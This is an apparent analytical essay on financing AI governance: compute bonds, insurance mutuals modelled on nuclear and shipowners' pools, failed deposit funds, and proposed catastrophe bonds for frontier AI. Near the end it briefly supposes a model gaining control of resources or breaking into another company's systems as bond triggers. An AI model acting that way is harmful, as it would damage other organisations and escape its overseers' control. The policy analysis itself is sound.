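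The post argues that many researchers join large AI companies because only those companies have enough chips, and that a generous public cluster would let them stay at universities. It also argues that the charity would slow the most advanced AI development by taking chips off the market.

The second argument looks weak, because buying chips would be an expensive and uncertain way to slow development. A charity's $1 billion order would be less than a tenth of what CoreWeave alone expects to earn in 2026, and it would give manufacturers another reason to expand.

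A commenter asked why one organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and also judge grant applications. Researchers could take cash instead, spend it with any provider, and use some of it for anything they needed more than computing.

Suppose a team receives $1 million of compute but can make good use of only $600,000 of it, because it has nobody to analyse further results. It will probably run some low-value experiments with the remaining $400,000. With cash, the team could have hired two engineers. The charity might get a bulk discount and offer 25 percent more computing hours for the same money, but extra hours don't help a team short of staff.

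The best reply in the discussion is that the market may be underpricing future computing. If AI systems become able to do valuable scientific research by themselves, an hour of chip time could be worth far more than it is now. A charity that owned chips could use them without paying the higher price, which a charity holding cash or ordinary credits would have to pay. Rents in 2026 show that older chips can gain value, but rents also fell sharply earlier that year. A charity that put most of its assets into chips would therefore be making a large bet with money meant for research.

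The post's author conceded that running a data centre was probably far too much overhead, but still thought that specialising in compute would simplify administration and appeal to donors. Another commenter doubted that it would appeal to donors, who may prefer to fund their favourite research rather than a mixture. Someone else answered that most large donors have neither the time nor the expertise to vet projects.

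The proposal seems more practical without the data centre, as a buyers' club. A charity could reserve several thousand chips from two or three providers, negotiate privacy and notice terms that a single laboratory couldn't get, and let each grantee choose between hours and cash. If most chose cash, the charity would learn that they weren't short of compute. Limited evidence suggests that a nonprofit can offer cheap computing once it has the machines. SMM found a Chinese university charging 38 percent less than a commercial platform for time on the same kind of graphics card, though it cautioned that subsidies and different costs make the two prices hard to compare.

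### Compute as a bond

An owner of compute can also put it up as security for a promise, and lose it if they break the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores this idea for the United States government. It considers a future in which the US gets AI systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks well before other countries do. Its adversaries might fear that the US would use these systems to threaten their survival, and might attack first. The US would then have a selfish reason to convince them that it would hold back.

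Making that promise believable is difficult. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would also promise restraint, and would spend heavily to look peaceful, because avoiding an early attack is worth even more to it. Damage to its reputation might not deter it either, since a sufficiently powerful country may no longer need other countries' goodwill. A deposit works differently, because the government gets it back, or goes on using it, only if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest consider signals of this type among the more promising.

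In the compute version of the proposal, the US places a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. Americans continue to use the chips remotely to train and run models. If the US breaks its promise, the host country may be able to seize or destroy them. The chips are easier to leave there indefinitely than a cash deposit, which would sit idle.

The deposit removes the incentive to break the promise only if

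p × L > G

Here p is the probability that the owner will forfeit the chips, L is what it would lose, and G is what it would gain by breaking the promise.

Suppose a company deposits 10,000 H100s with two years of useful life left. If it lost them, renting replacements at the Nebius price would cost about $790 million over the two years. If the company thinks there is an even chance that the custodian will notice a breach and act, its expected loss is about $395 million. That is enough to deter a breach worth $300 million but not one worth $1 billion, which is only a thousandth of the value of a $1 trillion company. Deterring the larger breach would take a deposit of more than 25,000 chips.

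A year later, the chips have one useful year left, so at the same rent the expected loss has halved. To prevent this, the terms would have to require the owner to replace ageing chips or add more. If rents fell, the bond would weaken further, because the company could replace the lost chips cheaply.

Patell and Guest note that Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, discuss a similar idea as a way of checking international agreements. That report describes a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement have jointly verified. In one scheme, countries install special verification hardware in their own data centres and use a jointly verified centre to run computations without exposing each other's secrets. Harack and colleagues think serious effort could make rules on AI work in data centres verifiable within a few years. Better checking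 would raise p, so a smaller deposit could deter the same breach.

### Three difficulties with the bond

Deciding when to return the deposit is difficult. If the US recovered its chips on a fixed date, or when AI reached a certain level, it could wait until then and break its promise once it had them back. The custodian could avoid this by holding the chips indefinitely while allowing remote use. Patell and Guest also suggest returning a deposit well after the US reaches an agreed level of AI development. This would give its rivals a limited period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

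The size of the deposit is harder to settle. A very large deposit is politically unrealistic, but a small one won't deter a government that expects to gain enormously. Advanced AI could also make the country so much richer that a deposit that seems huge today becomes trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips don't suit the second suggestion, because a richer country with better factories could presumably make many more of them.

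The owner might also take the deposit back by force. A country strong enough to overwhelm its adversary may also be strong enough to overwhelm the host of the chips. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin. The US would then have to strike the adversary and the host at once, which is harder than striking one.

Patell and Guest call the mechanism speculative. They think the US is very unlikely to agree to it today, and say it is far from obvious that the US should. They discuss it as an option if the danger of a preventive war became much greater.

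### Could a non-state custodian hold one?

A charity or private trustee could hardly hold computing power as a bond for a powerful state's promise. The government of whatever country housed the data centre could enter it, whatever the contract said. The state that made the promise could threaten the host country, sanction the custodian's bank or block the supply of spare parts. Citibank, which has far greater resources than any charity, froze $20 billion of climate grants after only a recommendation from the FBI. A government might hold the chips instead, while a non-state body took a smaller role, such as publishing a finding on whether the state had broken its promise.

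A bond for a company's promise is more plausible, because a company can't send soldiers to take back its chips. The custodian could keep them in a building that it controls and disconnect them from the network or the power supply. This needs no new technology and allows a gradual response. The custodian could cut off a tenth of the chips for a week over a late report and save forfeiture for a serious breach. Outsiders are more likely to believe that the custodian will impose a penalty if it can impose a small one.

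It would be much harder for the custodian to know what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several tools that don't yet exist in a form good enough for governance, including meters built into chips, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways to verify work without exposing it. Even with these tools, the company could do forbidden work on other chips. Because p would be close to zero for a secret breach, a bond is better suited to a promise whose breach would be public, such as a promise not to release a model until an independent laboratory has tested it.

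The contract would need careful drafting, because American and English courts can refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, and a company about to lose $790 million of computing power would ask them to. The parties might reduce this risk by transferring ownership of the chips at the start and giving the company a right to use them for as long as it complies. An arbitrator chosen in advance could decide whether the company had breached the contract, since the custodian would have a stake in the outcome.

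The company would lose most from forfeiture if it kept its most important models on the deposited chips, but then a charity's building would contain some of the most valuable software in the world and attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. If the company used the chips only for routine work, a break-in would do less damage, but the company would also have less to lose from forfeiting them.

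Forfeited chips, like withheld grant money, should go to a third party. Destroying them would waste a scarce resource. The custodian could instead wipe them and give them to a research programme that neither it nor the company controls, along with enough money to run them.

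## Setting up an insurance fund owned by its members

The members of an insurance mutual own the insurer, so they keep any surplus and usually have to cover at least part of a shortfall. This means a company can lose money because another member was careless, whereas a company that puts up chips as a bond loses them only if it breaks its own promise.

### How the money moves

Suppose 20 companies form a mutual and each pays a premium of $3 million a year. In a quiet year, small claims and running costs take $20 million of the $60 million, and the other $40 million goes into reserves. After five quiet years the mutual has $200 million, ignoring interest. It has also bought *reinsurance* (insurance for insurers), which will pay the part of any loss between $300 million and $700 million.

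In the sixth year one member has an accident that costs $500 million. The reinsurers pay $200 million, and the mutual must cover the other $300 million. It spends its whole reserve and charges the members for the remaining $100 million, or $5 million each. This charge is a *retrospective premium*, a payment that members owe only after a loss. If two members have gone bankrupt and the rules let the mutual pass on their share, the other 18 pay about $5.6 million each.

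Retrospective premiums, which members pay only after a loss, spare them from tying up cash against a disaster that may never happen. But a member can delay payment, refuse to pay or go bankrupt when the premium is due, and it is most likely to do so if the event that caused the loss has hurt it too.

A mutual can try to prevent losses by inspecting its members. It can charge a careless member more, or refuse to renew its cover. Losing cover is a serious threat to a company that can't legally operate without insurance. The threat is less useful against the largest member, because the mutual would lose that member's premiums.

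### Why members watch one another, and when they don't

Insurance creates *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Suppose one of the 20 companies can save $2 million a year by skipping a safety measure, but this raises its expected annual losses by $10 million. Without insurance, skipping the measure would leave it $8 million worse off. In a mutual that charges everyone the same premium, it pays only a twentieth of the extra losses, or $0.5 million, so it gains $1.5 million.

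The other 19 members together lose $9.5 million, or $0.5 million each. If an inspection costs $1 million, none of them would pay for it alone to save $0.5 million, but splitting the bill among all 20 members brings it down to $50,000 each. A surcharge of more than $1.5 million then removes the gain from skipping the measure.

Both mutuals and insurers with outside shareholders could send inspectors, but Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that mutuals do it better because their members profit directly from fewer accidents, know more about one another's risks and can apply peer pressure. He finds that nearly all the most prominent cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals, and he favours a mutual for frontier developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says didn't fund the research.

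Members who know one another well can also hide problems together. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer. According to Trout, the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners after damaging evidence about both began to come out. An accident anywhere hurts the whole industry's reputation, so members have a reason to prevent accidents but also to keep quiet about the causes.

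Members may also tolerate a bad practice they all share, since a surcharge for it would fall on everyone. The law can make this worse if courts judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, because an insurer that covers the whole industry can then limit its claims by keeping standards low. Trout therefore thinks regulation by insurers works better under *strict liability*, where a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

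### The American nuclear arrangement

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for people harmed by an accident at an American nuclear power plant. It combines ordinary insurance with a retrospective premium. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025.

The first $500 million comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies. Each site has its own policy, and the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. American Nuclear Insurers explains that the $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, so it doesn't reset each year.

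If covered damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. If that might not be enough, they can owe another 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor, which adds $750 million. Including the first $500 million, the total is about $16.3 billion, which is the most the industry has to pay. Above that, Congress has committed only to deciding whether more relief is needed.

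For example, an accident that caused $5 billion of covered damage would cost each owner about $47 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe nearly $950 million, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant.

The American Nuclear Society notes that the owners would pay in annual instalments. Federal rules limit these to a little under $25 million per reactor, so the scheme could collect only about $2.3 billion a year. After a $10 billion accident, victims would wait years for some of their money unless someone advanced it.

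After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that a nuclear plant's owner might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site after an accident. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, in addition to the fund for eventual demolition. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the plant operators, provides this cover.

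Three Mile Island is still the main test of nuclear liability insurance. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Because the payments didn't exceed the first layer of coverage, the accident didn't test whether reactor owners would pay a retrospective premium, which is charged after an accident.

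### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants, and it charges more where they find problems. Its ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with the industry's own safety index. This suggests that the inspectors can recognise badly run plants, though it doesn't prove that those plants improved afterwards.

The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

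The Three Mile Island accident happened while American Nuclear Insurers was covering the plant. Skeptics of regulation by insurance emphasize this, and Trout concedes that they have a point. He takes the accident as evidence that mutuals work better than insurers owned by outside investors.

The better evidence comes from the industry's next step, which was to set up NEIL and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their performance. Only INPO members can buy NEIL policies, and INPO's findings now affect their premiums. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Trout credits this system with raising safety substantially across the industry.

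The mutual's share of the credit is hard to determine, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and every operator had just seen what an accident could do to its business. INPO also relied on a regulator that could take away a licence.

The retrospective premium doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. Congress added it in 1975, so for four years before Three Mile Island the owners stood to pay for one another's mistakes. Yet they formed neither a mutual nor an effective body to police themselves until after the accident, perhaps because they found it easy to ignore a payment they might never have to make.

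### The cap as a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against damage above it. To estimate its value roughly, suppose an accident causing $100 billion of harm happens once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. About $84 billion of that is above the cap, so the expected uncovered harm is about $840,000 a year for each reactor. That is not far below what a single-reactor site pays each year for its first $500 million of cover. If the accident is ten times rarer, the figure falls to $84,000. Nobody knows the true probability well enough to say which figure is closer.

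The case for the cap is that utilities wouldn't have built reactors without it. The NRC says the cap helped encourage private investment. Trout adds that a high cap probably does little to weaken safety, because a company already facing ruinous costs is unlikely to take much more care to avoid even larger ones. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should bear losses above the cap, which will fall on the victims unless Congress steps in with taxpayers' money.

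Raising the limit could also push a weak utility into bankruptcy, because it would face a larger call. In 2021 the NRC reported to Congress on the potential burden of higher retrospective premiums. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what justifies using public money to underwrite private technological risk, particularly where the technology doesn't clearly provide a public good. People who value low-carbon electricity will find the nuclear subsidy easier to accept.

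### The shipowners' clubs

Shipowners use mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs to insure their liability to other people, such as for an oil spill or an injured sailor. The twelve clubs in the International Group together cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

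A large claim passes through several layers. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27* sets out the current limits:

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through a shared pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly outside reinsurers, in three layers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further reinsurance policy that the clubs buy together |

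On a $1 billion claim, the owner's club would pay the first $10 million, the pool the next $90 million and the reinsurance programme the remaining $900 million.

The clubs also own Hydra, a reinsurer in Bermuda that covers the pool's share of a claim above $30 million. According to the International Group of P&I Clubs, Hydra holds each club's assets in a separate, ring-fenced account. The clubs can keep premiums there that they would otherwise pay to outside reinsurers. They can also share large claims without exposing all of one club's money to another's creditors.

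Sharing claims could tempt a club to accept badly run ships, since the other clubs would pay most of any loss between $10 million and $100 million. The pool counters this by charging less to clubs with a good record. One club, West, had a share of 7.63 percent in the year to February 2026, which its *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) describes as comparatively low because of its recent record. At that rate, another club's $100 million claim would cost West about $6.9 million, some of it through Hydra.

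The clubs hold about $6.8 billion in combined reserves (Gallagher Specialty, 2026). In the latest financial year they lost about $250 million on insurance but made $1.1 billion on their investments. They can't rely on investment returns to cover such losses every year, and claims have been heavy. The board of West P&I noted that pool claims for the 2024/25 policy year were the costliest on record at that stage.

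Reinsurance is also likely to cost more. *P&I reinsurance rates expected to increase further heading into 27/28 renewals* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) links the change in the market to the Dali, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. Under pooling, one ship's accident normally raises prices for everyone. The clubs can pass the increase on to a very large number of shipowners, most of whom had no accident that year.

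### Ohio, March 1985

Private funds that insured bank deposits had a much worse record. Several American states allowed savings institutions (thrifts) to insure their deposits with such funds instead of with the federal government. *Lessons from the Collapse of Three State-Chartered Private Deposit Insurance Funds* (Todd 1994) lists failures in Mississippi in 1976, Nebraska and California in 1983, Ohio and Maryland in 1985, Utah and Colorado in 1987, and Rhode Island in 1991. Some other funds closed without costing depositors anything.

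The Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund covered 71 state-regulated thrifts. *How Are the Ex-ODGF Thrifts Doing?* (Watro 1988) describes most of them as small and conservatively managed, with assets of less than $50 million. But one member, Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati, had assets of more than $1.4 billion. The fund's assets were about $130 million, only 9 percent of Home State's.

Home State had lent about $670 million to ESM, a Florida securities dealer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *70 S&Ls Shut by Ohio to Stem Depositor Panic*, ESM had backed these loans with government securities that it also used to back other loans. ESM closed on 4 March 1985. Home State faced losses of about $145 million, more than its own capital and the whole insurance fund combined, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Unfoldings in Ohio* (1986).

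Depositors withdrew about $100 million from Home State on 7 and 8 March, and it didn't open the next day. On 10 March the governor, Richard Celeste, announced that it would stay closed. Customers of other thrifts in the fund could see that the money insuring their savings was nearly gone, and began to make withdrawals too. On 15 March Celeste closed the other 70 thrifts.

Members had paid for the fund by placing deposits with it, which made its collapse more dangerous. When Home State wiped it out, they lost money as well as their insurance. Rebuilding it would have taken nearly $1.9 million from each of the 70 surviving members. For a thrift with $50 million of assets, that is almost 4 percent of the total, probably enough to consume most of its capital. Demanding that money during a run could have ruined sound institutions.

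In June another Cincinnati thrift, Hunter Savings, took over Home State, and the state put up public money to make the sale possible. By then the members had lost their fund and customers had gone without access to their savings.

Edward Kane, an economist at Ohio State University, thought the trouble had been building for some time. In *Who Should Learn What from the Failure and Delayed Bailout* (1987), he argues that misleading accounts and underfunded insurance can delay a crisis but make it worse.

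*The Ohio Banking Crisis*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, didn't blame private insurance. It pointed out that state law let the fund insure only Ohio's state-chartered thrifts, so the fund couldn't spread its risk across the country. That criticism is fair, but more members elsewhere would have helped only if the fund had also limited its exposure to its largest member. The federal thrift insurer was itself in deep trouble by the end of the decade, and the depositors it covered were safer mainly because taxpayers backed it.

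### Rhode Island, January 1991

The Rhode Island Share and Deposit Indemnity Corporation (RISDIC) failed almost six years after Ohio's fund, which left it time to learn from Ohio's experience. In *Lessons from the Rhode Island Banking Crisis*, Pulkkinen and Rosengren attribute RISDIC's failure to concentrated risks, control by the institutions it insured, and poor supervision of those institutions.

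The fund was small, all its members were in one small state, and they had lent heavily against real estate, so a fall in property prices could hurt many of them at once. In theory, controlling the fund should have encouraged members to police one another. But the managers who would have had to discipline a weak institution were colleagues of the people who ran it, and strict rules would have applied to their own institutions too.

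Many stronger institutions left for federal insurance, especially after the failures in Ohio and Maryland. RISDIC responded by covering larger accounts. From 1985 it insured up to $500,000 per account for institutions that paid extra, and some types of account without limit, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Bank Holidays & Fund Suspensions*. Deposits in its large, weak members grew.

*Adverse selection* occurs when a single price drives out the safest customers. Suppose a fund has ten members, five with expected losses of $1 million a year and five with $3 million, and charges each of them $2 million. The five safer members find cover elsewhere for $1.2 million and leave, and the fund now needs $3 million from each of the rest.

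RISDIC failed after two of its members closed. One was Heritage Loan & Investment, whose president had embezzled about $13 million. On 1 January 1991, his first day in office, Governor Bruce Sundlun closed the 45 remaining members. This froze 10 percent of all deposits in the state and the accounts of 300,000 people, about one in three residents.

Some customers waited nearly three years to get all their deposits back. Rhode Island set up an agency that borrowed money to repay them and used part of the state sales tax to service the debt, so shoppers paid for losses that the members were supposed to cover.

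### What a mutual needs

As with the RACER Trust's shared reserve, adding members helps only if their losses are reasonably independent. For N members of equal size, the typical swing in the average loss per member is

σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

σ is the standard deviation of one member's loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' losses. If losses are independent, ρ is zero, and growing from 10 members to 100 cuts the standard deviation of the average loss per member from 32 percent of σ to 10 percent. If ρ is 0.2, the same growth cuts it only from 53 percent to 46 percent, and adding more members can't bring it below about 45 percent.

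Unequal size among members has a similar effect. Suppose one member accounts for 40 percent of a fund's risk and 60 others for 1 percent each. Adding the squares of these shares and dividing 1 by the result gives about six, which means the 61 members spread risk only about as well as six equal members would. Ohio's fund had this weakness, whereas no single reactor or ship dominates its pool.

Even a well-spread fund can suffer one enormous loss. It can pay only if

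R + I + q × N × c ≥ M

where M is the loss, R the reserves, I the reinsurance, c the most that each member can owe in a call, and q the share of those calls that members pay in time. For a $10 billion nuclear accident, the first layer supplies $0.5 billion, and the owners would have to pay about 63 percent of the $15 billion they can owe. In Ohio the fund couldn't cover even the initial loss, and during a run q would have been close to zero.

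| | Nuclear liability | Shipowners' clubs | Ohio | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Owners of 95 reactors | 12 clubs, with 90 percent of ocean-going tonnage | 71 thrifts | 45 at the end |
| Are losses independent? | Mostly, though an accident hurts the whole industry's reputation | Mostly | No, once the run began | No, because of real estate and the run |
| Can anyone discipline a careless member? | Insurers can charge more, and the NRC can stop the plant | Clubs can refuse cover, and a bad record raises a club's share | Nobody stopped Home State from lending $670 million to one dealer | The members controlled the fund |
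| Can the fund collect after a loss? | Yes, but slowly | Yes, from the other clubs | Not without endangering small members | Not quickly enough |

These cases also differ in how quickly claims must be paid, and a retrospective premium suits slow claims much better. People injured in an accident may wait years for a settlement, which gives insurers time to collect from members. Depositors can demand cash immediately, and a rumour that the fund is short of money is enough to create more claims.

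Adding members spreads each loss more widely but also leaves each member with little reason to find out what the others are doing. In the earlier example, each of 20 members bore $0.5 million of the cost of one company's carelessness. With 200 members, each would bear $50,000. A large mutual therefore depends more on paid inspectors and on its managers' willingness to act on what the inspectors find. The managers need enough independence to surcharge or expel a company whose executives sit on the board. RISDIC's managers evidently lacked that independence.

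Members can make their promises to pay more reliable by securing them in advance. Each could give the mutual a *letter of credit*, a bank's promise to pay on demand even if the member objects. If the bank charged 1 percent a year, a $5 million letter would cost the member $50,000 annually. A bank might refuse to issue the letter to a shaky company, or charge it much more, and the mutual would learn of the problem before a loss.

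## Fitting insurance funds to frontier AI

Frontier developers would be hard to insure through a mutual because there are only a handful of them and a flaw in one company's model could harm thousands of its customers at once. Several groups have proposed insurance funds for them anyway, partly because ordinary insurers were pulling back from AI coverage in 2026.

### What insurers offered in 2026

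Most businesses that use AI have relied on *silent coverage*, which comes from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers never priced this risk, and many now want to stop covering it. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that businesses will use less AI if these exclusions become normal.

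The insurer W.R. Berkley asked for permission to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose its cover just because someone suing it mentioned AI. But insurers don't always apply the exclusions they get permission for, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own.

A few specialists sell explicit AI cover, in small amounts. Armilla's policies go up to $25 million per customer, and those of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Mosaic and Munich Re began offering AI developers cover for defined performance failures, initially up to 15 million euros or dollars, as Mixides reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (2026). Insurers seem more willing to cover AI data centres than AI models. Insurance Times described a facility from ATA, an underwriting firm, for the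 data centres' investors, lenders and operators.

OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered a *captive*, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its owner. A captive sets money aside for losses, but the owner still bears them.

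Developers may not want much more cover than this. *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them poor customers because they are large enough to bear most losses themselves and understand the risk far better than insurers do.

CSIS's survey, which covers developments to about August 2026, describes no working developers' mutual, AI catastrophe pool or federal backstop. The closest American laws deal with reporting and verification. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Connecticut will license up to five private verifiers of AI systems in a pilot starting in July 2027. China's stated policy goes further. In March 2026, four of its agencies called for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance for AI and other favoured technologies.

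The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop as cyber insurance did, and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They may well be right about everyday losses, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and Trout notes that most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into four tiers, from those that insurers explicitly cover to those outside conventional private insurance. Most of the proposed funds are for the last tier.

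### Who would hold the money

Trout thinks governments should require the few frontier AI developers to insure against named catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure, for about $2 billion or more each. Coverage from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, wouldn't count. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance like the nuclear industry's.

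Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. Even if $2 billion of cover were available at those rates, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer that must have insurance and can't buy it has a strong reason to help found a mutual.

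If the developers couldn't agree, the government would make insurers form a *joint underwriting association*, in which many insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone. Trout expects the association to charge more than a mutual would, which would give the developers a reason to agree. The law would need to allow time to set up the mutual or the association, because a mandate that took effect too early would halt the developers' work.

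He warns against a looser mandate that applies to many companies, requires only about $100 million of cover and allows exclusions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captive insurers if the law let them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts a developers' mutual inside a larger structure. Ordinary insurers would take part but couldn't supply most of the money. If an accident bankrupted the company responsible, a *residual liability* rule could make the other developers pay what it still owed. The government would cover losses above the industry's share, and in return it could require security measures and charge premiums. It could also give the insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models.

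Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI are among the co-authors, but this doesn't commit them or their employers to the idea. Several others work for insurers or brokers, which would gain from a larger market.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop now but hold it back until the country has better data on AI incidents. A company would rely first on its private insurance, then on a pool that the industry funds after a loss, and only then on the government. CSIS suggests about $500 million for the first layer and the low tens of billions for the second, and credits those figures to Trout and colleagues. They give similar figures for the nuclear scheme and describe the proportions in their own AI diagram as illustrative. A separate proposal from April 2025 also has three layers, including an industry-run risk pool.

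Under the CSIS plan, the law would define in advance which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. Otherwise, lawyers could argue for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers were in dispute until January 2024 over about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

A government backstop could expose the public to more danger even in years without a disaster, because developers might take more risks if they knew the government stood behind them. CSIS's claim that a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out therefore seems too generous.

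*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) gives the state a larger role. The government would insure the risks that private insurers can't, and charge premiums that reflected the risk. It would spend the premiums on safety research, while private forecasters competed to estimate the dangers. This might prevent accidents, but money spent on research isn't available to pay victims, so taxpayers would have to cover a large claim.

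*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) models its proposed insurance pools on the shipowners' clubs. Finance, health care and human resources would each have a pool, with members including sellers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. An employer that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, for example, would have to join. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a member that had been negligent or broken its rules. The pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the portion between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. The design is better suited to harms such as biased hiring than to a national disaster.

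| Proposal | Who holds the fund | Who pays | What it covers | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | A developers' mutual or, failing that, an association of insurers | Frontier developers | Named catastrophes, up to $2 billion or more | Requires the cover and bars captives |
| Trout and colleagues' mutual | The mutual, alongside insurers | Frontier developers | Catastrophes caused by their models | Pays above the industry's share |
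| CSIS's staged backstop | Insurers, then an industry pool | The insured companies, then the industry, then taxpayers | Certified failures that hit many customers at once | Stands behind the industry pool |
| *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* | The government | AI companies, through premiums | Harm that private insurers can't cover | Insures the risk and funds research |
| Afroze's sector pools | A mutual pool in each sector | Sellers and users of AI | Harm from autonomous AI systems | Makes membership compulsory |

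### Five members who each owe $2 billion

Suppose five frontier developers form a mutual, and each promises to pay up to $2 billion after a loss. The promises total $10 billion. But the accident may ruin the company that caused it, which would leave $8 billion. If customers and investors then abandon the whole industry and a second member fails, only $6 billion is left. To be sure of $10 billion after one failure, the mutual would need each member to promise $2.5 billion, or about $3.3 billion to be sure of it after two.

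The nuclear scheme divides its $15 billion of calls among 95 reactors. It would lose about 1 percent of the money if the owner of a single reactor failed, but 21 percent if an owner of 20 reactors did. The AI mutual would lose about as much as that larger share if any one member failed, so the number of reactors overstates how well the nuclear scheme spreads its risk. After an accident at a small owner's plant, however, the nuclear scheme could still collect nearly all the money, while the AI mutual has no members that small.

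The developers could probably promise more. Two billion dollars is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's value of over $1 trillion, and promises of $20 billion each would bring the total to $100 billion. But a highly valued company may not have the cash to pay, and an AI catastrophe would probably cut the value of every member just when the mutual billed them.

Letters of credit would help here too. At a 1 percent fee, a $2 billion letter would cost each member $20 million a year. A bank might well refuse to guarantee $20 billion for one AI company, let alone for five.

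### Collecting the money before the disaster

A *catastrophe bond* raises money from investors in advance. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes one for AI. It would work like this:

1. A developer sets up a *special purpose vehicle*, a separate legal entity that exists only for the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets.
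3. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined disaster happens before the bond expires, the vehicle pays out some or all of the money and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back.

The vehicle is therefore the custodian. The developer can't spend the money on chips, and the investors can't withdraw it if they lose confidence. Payment doesn't depend on anyone being solvent after the disaster, as it does when a mutual calls on its members for money. The terms should require the vehicle to pay victims directly, or a trust for them, because if it paid a developer that then went bankrupt, the developer's other creditors could claim a share.

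This security is expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that the bond would lose an average of 2 percent of its value a year and that investors would want 10 to 14 percent in return. At 12 percent, $100 million of cover costs $12 million a year, six times the expected loss. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of only about $350 million to $500 million.

Investors have a reason to be wary of such bonds, because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares. Some hedge funds could offset this by betting against those shares. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bonds could do much, and note that they provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

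The harder problem is defining the *trigger*, the event that releases the money. It could be a court award of damages or something measurable, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, or AI-related losses across the industry reaching a set total.

A bond that paid whenever a model broke into another company's systems would have paid out after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although CSIS reports that the incident did no substantial harm. Requiring a court award first would avoid paying for such incidents, but might leave the victims of a real disaster waiting for years. Basing payment on an industry-wide total avoids arguments about whose model was to blame, but rewards careful developers less because other developers' accidents count too.

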